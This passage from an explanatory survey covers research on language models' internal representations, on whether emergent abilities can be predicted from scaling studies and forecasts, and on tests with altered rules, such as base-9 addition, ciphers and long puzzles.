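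The team also represented the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into a combination of up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only 10–15% of each representation's variance but had most of the effect on the answers to 90 prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
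|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Part of the representation made up of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word directions held fixed | 6% |

The same component can serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Such reuse could help a model answer a question it has never seen if it already has the concept and the operation, but the swap failed in nearly half of the trials even at double strength.

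Most of the model's ordinary work does not seem to depend on these word directions. They never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations. When the team removed the ten strongest at every position in a band of layers, most predictions on general text changed little, and the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. But under the heaviest version of the removal, its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero, and its translations and summaries became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working.

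Anthropic invited a commentary by Dehaene and colleagues and shared a draft with them in advance. For that commentary, Nanda, who now leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the tests on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. He found the evidence for a kind of working memory convincing and reproduced the results on words in different languages and on misspelled words. The tests of planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, and he thought a mistake by his team or the weaker model might be the cause. The result for questions with an unspoken step was ambiguous, because swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspected that the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. The evidence that models plan rhymes therefore comes from two methods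 that Anthropic applied to its own models.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, by Ostrow, Qian and colleagues at MIT and Cornell (October 2026), explains what the lens tends to find. It points out that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Averaging favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, stay steady over later positions in the text and are similar in different contexts. A document's topic is likely to meet these conditions, unlike the part of speech of the current word. The paper also proves that a direction the lens selects can explain almost any share of the variance in the activations, so the figure of 10% is a poor measure of how important these directions are.

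Because of the same preference, a model can use a quantity that does not appear in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions did not move the line breaks. When they asked directly how long a line was, the model output 46. This time numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to 65.

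## Scaling studies and forecasts: whether new abilities can be predicted

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it, so they train a series of smaller models and extrapolate from the results. This works well for the average loss, which has followed fitted curves as scale increased more than ten-million-fold. Scores on particular tasks are much harder to predict, and developers have no scores to extrapolate from for an ability that nobody has thought of.

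### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Wei and colleagues add that nobody could predict these abrupt abilities just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, so the abilities would often be unforeseen as well.

One of their main sources was GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tasks from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) when the input included dozens of solved examples.

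| Parameters | General-knowledge questions | Two-digit addition | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 55.5 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 100.0 | 0.4 |

The models got steadily better at general knowledge. On addition problems, they improved little until the size doubled from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, when the score rose from 12% to 56%. None of them could restore a word spelled backwards. Someone who saw only the first six rows could have extended the general-knowledge column fairly well but would probably have guessed far too low for addition.

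The scores also depend on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73% of the sums right with one solved example in the prompt instead of 50, and 15% with none.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The size at which an ability appears varies between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models began to succeed at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on 14 tasks that much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason.

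Tests on small models can also lead developers to reject techniques that work on larger ones. Asking a model to work step by step gave better results than asking for the answer alone, but only in models with around 100 billion parameters. One method of fine-tuning models to follow instructions worsened those with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved one with 68 billion. Another team soon got instruction fine-tuning to work at 11 billion parameters with a different network design.

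In another case, experts misdiagnosed why a model failed. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and that a model that read text in both directions might do better. PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance without the suggested changes.

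### A smooth trend behind a sudden jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per digit | All ten digits correct | Average number of wrong digits |
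|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 accuracy per digit is a large improvement, but most of it doesn't show when only complete answers are counted. The last step, from 0.9 to 0.99, then looks like the sudden arrival of an ability. If the loss per digit falls smoothly as models grow, the accuracy per digit also rises smoothly, and the jump comes from raising that accuracy to the tenth power.

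Small test sets can hide early progress. A model that answers 0.1% of addition problems correctly has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. Its developers would record a score of zero and might conclude that it can't add at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct each one, the jumps turned into gradual improvement. When they kept the strict score but generated many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

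"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Over 92% of the abrupt abilities that others had claimed on these tasks appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice, which give no credit for near misses. For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score based on the probabilities the models assigned to the options. Chance may also have contributed to some of the claims, because about 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families of models give nearly 90,000 combinations in which to find a jump.

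They also produced jumps on purpose, using small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell steadily as the networks grew, but when they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly.

### What partial credit leaves out

Partial-credit scoring shows progress, but users often need the whole answer to be right. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong place or nowhere, and a program that is 99% correct may not run. In such cases, a model becomes useful when its score for fully correct answers rises, even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

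A smooth trend can still be hard to extrapolate, because small errors in predicting accuracy on each step become large errors in predicting success on the whole task, and they grow with the length of the task. Suppose a forecaster predicts an accuracy of 0.97 per digit, give or take 0.02. The predicted chance of getting ten digits right is then anywhere between 60% and 90%. For a job with 100 steps, each as reliable as one digit, the predicted chance of success is between 0.6% and 37%.

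The exponent also doesn't account for all of GPT-3's jump in addition. The sum of two two-digit numbers has two or three digits. If the errors were independent, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's overall score of 11.9% would imply an accuracy of between 0.34 and 0.49 per digit, and the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy per digit would be between 0.74 and 0.82. This calculation is rough because carrying makes errors depend on one another, but accuracy per digit still rises steeply.

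Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks where small models scored near chance, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling as the models grew. They objected that this didn't predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also pointed out that scores jump on some tasks with no intermediate steps, such as multiple choice. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the clearest jumps within MMLU were in the social sciences and humanities, where long calculations are rare. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple choice also has a threshold, since a model gets no credit until it rates the correct option above the others.

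Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledge that language models may still have abrupt abilities, and that some jumps could be real while others come from the scoring. Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The study doesn't support this claim, because it found its smooth trends in hindsight and didn't forecast how a future model would perform.

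### Thresholds that survive smoother scores

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, reports that some jumps remain even under smooth measures, which would mean that scoring does not fully explain them. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, tested saved versions from throughout training, and compared their scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes scored similarly at the same loss. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

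Du and colleagues repeated the test with two smooth measures. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which for a question with C options is

B = Σⱼ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²

where pⱼ is the probability of option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that divides its probability equally among four options gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a perfect one gets 0. Both measures changed direction at about the same loss as accuracy did. A smooth score can therefore stay flat for a long time before it improves, and while it is flat, there is no trend to extend.

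The threshold has limited use for prediction because researchers must train a model past it to find it. The loss value also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 may correspond to different levels of ability in different model families. The flat stretch may also be due to the test's answer format. MMLU requires a model to have knowledge of the subject and to answer with the letter of an option, so a model that has the knowledge but hasn't learned the format will score no better than one without the knowledge.

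### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling curves rest on a single training run at each size because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

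At many model sizes, some training runs produced models that could do the longer sums and others did not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually.

Suppose that successful training runs score 90% and the rest score 0%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily from 18% to 72%. A developer who trains one model of each size might see 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and would report a sudden jump at the third size. With other random seeds, the jump could come earlier or later.

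Part of the change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No single-layer model could do the longer sums, however wide the team made it. Successful runs first appeared at a certain minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The team therefore distinguishes the size at which a model can learn a skill from the larger size at which it usually does.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had produced the two groups. They replaced exact match with a measure that changes smoothly, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and the groups remained. This counts against the view that a good enough measure always reveals a steady trend.

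They couldn't afford hundreds of full training runs for a real language model, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different sets of random numbers for each mixture.

With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every copy scored around or above that level. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level with only 10%. The groups near zero had failed to give answers in the required form, so the experiment mostly shows models learning a format and is weaker evidence that knowledge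 or reasoning arrives by chance.

### Moving attention patterns into an earlier version

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change that makes an ability appear in a model. They studied the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

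In one task, the model read the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and had to predict that 9 came next. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to do this, as did all ten with 410 million, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models tended to learn it earlier, though the timing varied greatly with the random seed. Within a run, the probability the model gave to the correct digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

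The team then applied activation patching to the last copy that failed and the first that succeeded. Using the same prompt for both, they replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time in the earlier copy with that head's pattern from the later copy. They picked the 16 replacements that most raised the probability of the correct answer, and made all 16 at once in the earlier copy.

This recovered most of the missing performance, although none of the model's parameters had changed. One important attention head attended to the previous token and another copied the token that had followed an earlier match, as in the induction heads described by Olsson's team. The method also worked when models had to complete a pattern or identify which of two people in a sentence received something.

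The earlier copy already had nearly everything it needed for the ability, but its output showed almost no sign of it. A developer who tested that copy would have recorded a failure shortly before the ability appeared. The result was shown in models far smaller than commercial ones, and mainly on single prompts. The team also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so a fresh test might show a less complete recovery.

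Baherwani and colleagues used artificial problems to study why such patterns are hard to learn. In one, each output digit depended on whether 3 particular digits out of 16 included an odd number of ones. There are 560 ways to choose the three. If the digits are random, knowing two of the right ones reveals nothing about the answer, so finding only some of them doesn't lower a network's loss. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the right digits for another part of the output. When the researchers biased the network's attention toward the correct digits from the start, it learned almost immediately.

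The experiment suggests how the discrete skills in Michaud's theory could arise, at least when a skill depends on combining information from a few scattered places. It also suggests why the timing is so hard to forecast, since networks found different digits first, and at different times, depending on the random seed.

### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers now make such forecasts by putting a smoother quantity between size and score. A common method has two steps:

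1. Train small models, measure the loss on the correct answers to a test, and fit a curve that relates this loss to training computation.
2. Use existing models to fit another curve, from the loss on the answers to accuracy, then read off the accuracy of the planned model.

The second curve is usually S-shaped, for example

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss on the correct answers, b is the level of guessing, a + b is the highest accuracy, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets its steepness. With four options, b is 0.25, and the accuracy stays near this level while L is far above L₀.

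Meta reported in 2024 that such a forecast, made over a ten-thousand-fold range of computation, only slightly underestimated the largest Llama 3 model's score on a test of school science. The same year, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues tried the method on eight multiple-choice tasks. Their small models took about 1% of the computation used for the two large models whose scores they wanted to predict. The forecasts for both large models were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four tasks and off by 6.9 points on average on the other four.

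OpenAI used a similar approach to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. The company extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation, and reported in 2023 that the forecast had been accurate.

A newer method makes use of worked solutions. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, start from the idea that a model which can't yet solve a problem may still recognise good steps when it reads them. They feed it an expert's solution and record, at each token, what it would have predicted. For each measure, they compute a weighted average

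Φ = Σₜ mₜwₜ / Σₜ wₜ

where mₜ could be 1 if the model's top prediction was the expert's token and 0 otherwise, and wₜ could be larger for rare tokens. For example, a model might predict the common word "the" correctly but miss the name of the theorem that the proof needs. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it would score 0.1 on these two tokens instead of 0.5. The team used ten measures and eight kinds of weight, or 80 combinations in all. They took the solutions from three strong open models, and didn't remove the wrong ones.

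The researchers first ranked 18 existing models on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. They fitted the best combination of measures on four tests and tried it on two others. The rankings it produced had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rankings based on the loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36. In a second experiment, the researchers used very small models to choose among 25 collections of training text for a model with a billion parameters. This matched the accuracy of direct testing with roughly a ten-thousandth of the computation.

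Their third experiment comes closest to predicting future abilities. They extrapolated test scores from early in a training run to a point with 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of other methods. This helps a developer decide whether to continue a run. But an 18-fold increase is small compared with the growth in computation between generations of large models, and the measures need worked solutions to the test problems.

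*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), by Charlie Snell and colleagues, deals with the harder case in which all available models still score at chance. The team noticed that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They described performance by a line that is flat and then rises, roughly

performance = B + A · max(0, E(D) − L)

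where B is the level of guessing, L is a model's pretraining loss, A is how fast the score improves, and E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins after fine-tuning on D examples. Suppose that it begins at a loss of 2.4 with 5,000 examples, 2.2 with 500 and 2.0 with 50. By extending this series to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, one can estimate when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

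Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. Using only models from before the jump, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have made it. This is one of the few methods that can forecast an ability from models that seem to lack it entirely. But the researchers checked it on tests where larger models were already known to succeed, and a fourfold increase in computation is small.

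### Where the predictions fail

Developers choose which forecasts to publish, so the successful ones may make new abilities look more predictable than they are. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing scaling data and found that scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could make a clear trend disappear.

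One reason is that the loss doesn't determine the score. Two models that both give the correct option a probability of 0.4 have the same loss on that answer. If one gives the other three options 0.2 each, it chooses correctly, but if the other gives 0.5 to a single wrong option, it chooses wrongly. In a 2024 follow-up to the work on scoring, Schaeffer and several co-authors identified this as a major obstacle to forecasting multiple-choice scores, because a forecaster must also predict how the probability of each wrong option will change. Patel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models with nearly identical loss on general text can differ considerably in what they can do. This doesn't conflict with Du's finding that equal loss meant equal scores, which came from models trained on the same data.

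Trends can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat falsehoods than smaller ones. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, later scored more than 20 points above chance on a multiple-choice version of the test, while smaller Gopher models had not beaten chance.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes another reversal as well as its successful forecast. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model is given a bet and its result and asked whether taking the bet was a good decision. Someone who pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100 has decided well even if they lose. Earlier models had become worse at this task as they grew, apparently because they rated decisions by their results. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

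Some researchers describe these changes in trend with a formula that joins several power laws. The formula can fit a jump or a reversal very well after it has happened, but the data from before the change may contain little information about where it will occur.

### Human forecasts

Human forecasters can use information that a fitted curve ignores, such as what laboratories are working on and how much they are spending. Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting competition tested their predictions in August 2021 with questions about four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best published score at the time was 6.9%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual result was 50.3%. Forecasters had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly optimistic.

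The result came from Minerva, a Google model further trained on mathematical text and published at the very end of June 2022. Until then the best published score was 6.9%, so the forecasters would have been too optimistic if the deadline had been a few days earlier. This makes a single score at a fixed date a noisy test of their judgement. The forecasters also underestimated the MMLU score by about ten percentage points, but they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately altered pictures, forecasting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

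Forecasters have also often underestimated AI progress on difficult technical tests in later years. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among AI experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

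The Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts. One question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming competition problems. When it was introduced in 2025, no model tested could solve any of the hard problems, so forecasters had no trend to extend. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was 14%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, but on an earlier set of problems, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable.

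Forecasts that cover more than one test often overestimate progress. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs have become good at detecting particular diseases in particular kinds of image, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also decide which scans to make, compare findings with a patient's history and talk to other doctors.

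Dates for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting website Metaculus have moved both ways. They came forward sharply in 2022 and 2023, to around 2026, and have since moved back. The median stood at August 2028 in July 2026. The question requires one system to do four things:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to pass a particular kind of Turing test;
- answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns;
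- score in the top quarter of test-takers on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam;
- learn to explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Language models have handled pronouns and school mathematics for some time, but few developers have a reason to teach a chatbot an old video game. The Turing test refers to a contest last held in 2019. A later date may therefore mean that forecasters expect slower progress, or doubt anyone will build and test a system that meets these particular criteria.

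### Forecasting a score and forecasting a kind of ability

All these forecasts are about abilities that somebody has already named. Fitting a curve requires test scores, Patel's method requires worked solutions, and Snell's requires examples for fine-tuning. Human forecasters can work without such data, but somebody has to ask them about a specific ability. Most of their errors, including the one on MATH, were about when an ability would arrive.

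An unforeseen ability can be one that arrives earlier than expected or one that nobody had considered. Better forecasting mainly helps with the first kind. For instance, tests of hacking skill existed well before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became known for its cyber ability in 2026, so developers could track that ability even if they misjudged how fast it would improve. Nobody can forecast an ability they haven't thought of. Wei makes this point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, in response to critics who think emergence is overstated. Nobody has tested every possible task, so nobody knows the full range of existing models' abilities.

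Large test collections such as BIG-Bench reduce the risk of missing an ability, since hundreds of contributors think of more tasks than one team would. In 2025, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune tried to automate the search for abilities. In their method, one language model invents tasks for another, writes instructions for judging the answers and keeps the tasks that reveal a surprising success or failure. The method found thousands of abilities in existing models, including some that a person might not have thought to check. It works only on models that have already been trained, and it can use only tasks that the first model can invent.

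## Tests on unfamiliar problems

A model can score well on a test because it has learned a general method, or because its training data included the same or very similar questions. The score alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers need problems that the model can't solve by repeating something it has seen. Such problems are hard to find when the training text contains versions of most questions that people ask.

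### Ruling out recall

One way to check whether a model is recalling answers is to write new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a public set that developers had used for years. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models with larger drops also tended to give higher probabilities to the text of the old problems, a sign that their training data contained test questions or answers, which is called contamination. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. But a new problem can resemble thousands of old ones, so this method mainly rules out recall of one particular answer.

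Researchers can also search the training text for the test questions, but they need access to the text, and the search finds only close copies. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. The model scored about as well as GPT-4 on several tests, and the usual search for shared word sequences did not detect the reworded questions.

A third method is to change a rule of a familiar task so that the familiar answer is wrong. A fourth is to describe an invented language and ask the model for text in it, so that correct answers look unlike anything in the training data.

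### Addition in base 9

Suppose a model gets the question "All numbers are in base 9. What is 27 + 62?" Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten.

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. Write the carried 1. The answer is 100.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100, because 27 stands for 25, 62 stands for 56, and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9. A model that ignores the instruction to use base 9 would answer 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses this sum to illustrate the method.

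In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four language models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. They also checked whether the models had understood the instruction by asking for the next number in each base. In base 9, for example, the number after 18 is 20. The table gives GPT-4's results as percentages.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 solved examples | Next number |
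|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 usually gave the correct next number when counting in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that its skill at addition depended partly on how often a base appeared in its training data. The fourth column is evidence that GPT-4 could do more than repeat memorized answers, because 16 examples raised its base-9 score from 39% to 88% without further training. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the gap that remained, and note that additional examples brought smaller and smaller gains.

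"Reasoning or Reciting?" reports that GPT-4's accuracy dropped across 11 tasks when the usual rules or assumptions were changed, though by very different amounts. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the rules said that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether a chess opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, little better than guessing, when the starting squares of knights and bishops were swapped. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense.

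Some altered tasks may be harder than the originals. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician asked for a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual one and then shift every note. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one, which would be surprising if they had relied on memory alone for the usual version.

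### The same test on reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models, usually called reasoning models, to write out long working before they answer. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which such a model solves a base-7 sum by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. This method relies on familiar base-10 addition, but it works for any base. It requires extra steps, each of which can go wrong.

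In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. On average, the models failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems.

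Those two figures differ in both base and operation, so they don't measure the effect of an unfamiliar base alone. The team also stopped each attempt at 10,240 tokens, so some long multiplications may not have finished. On three-digit base-7 addition, the smallest model was right on its first attempt only 8% of the time but solved 98% of the problems within 32 attempts. It could evidently carry out the procedure, though very unreliably. It solved no base-7 multiplication problems with seven or more digits.

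Models also do better when a problem changes a stated condition than when they must work out an unstated quantity. Suppose Ana paid 11 euros for a notebook and four pens at 2 euros each. To find what she would have paid with six pens, a model must first work out that the notebook cost 3 euros. *Executable Counterfactuals* reports that GPT-4o scored 93.1% on school mathematics problems that changed only a stated condition, but 68.6% on those that required finding a hidden quantity. The score of a reasoning model based on Qwen 32B dropped from 75.3% to 60.7%.

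More recent models still make mistakes on open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six of them to trace the consequences of imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. Unlike a base-9 sum, the paper's questions have no single correct answer, so they are a weaker test of whether a model can follow a changed rule exactly.

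### Likely and unlikely answers

A simple cipher can test whether familiar text influences a model's answers. Rot-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". Rot-2 moves each letter two places, giving "jgnnq". The procedure is the same, but rot-13 is much more common on the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues at Princeton predicted that models trained to predict text would do better on common tasks and on tasks whose right answer was a likely piece of text, even where neither factor should matter.

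GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the hidden sentence was a likely one and 13% when it was unlikely. It also did much better on rot-13 than on rot-2. McCoy and colleagues explain the first result with Bayes' rule:

P(sentence | message) ∝ P(message | sentence) × P(sentence)

Suppose imperfect decoding leaves two candidates for a word. The coded letters fit the correct one twice as well, but the other is ten times as common in that position. The wrong word is then five times as probable. A perfect decoder would avoid this problem because the letters would rule out all but one candidate.

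In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy's team found that o1, OpenAI's first model trained for reasoning, was much better than earlier models at rare versions of tasks. But its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how likely the sentence was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

### New numbers and useless remarks

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Each model's score varied from one set to another, and most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o stayed at about 95%.

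Variation in a model's scores between question sets is weak evidence of memorisation. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its answers are independent, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of three percentage points. Over 50 sets, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 13 points by chance.

Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, yet several models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 percentage points, o1-preview's by 17.5 and the worst-affected model's by about 65. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model that has learned to use all of them will usually be right, but it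 will fail when a problem includes a number that doesn't matter.

A 2025 study known as *CatAttack* found a similar weakness in reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The models were more than twice as likely to answer a mathematics problem incorrectly when it had an added remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Most of their answers were still correct, because the models rarely made mistakes without the remark.

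### Long puzzles

Apple researchers started a much bigger dispute in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They used puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

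"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with similar models that answered more directly. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models also wrote shorter reasoning as they approached the point of failure, even though they had tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

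Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied with a short paper that listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. It made three objections:

- The Tower of Hanoi test required every move in writing, and models sometimes stopped because the list was getting too long.
- Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can solve them.
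- Models could write a short program that printed the solution for 15 disks.

Lawsen later said he had intended the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The objection invalidates the scores for the larger river crossings, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

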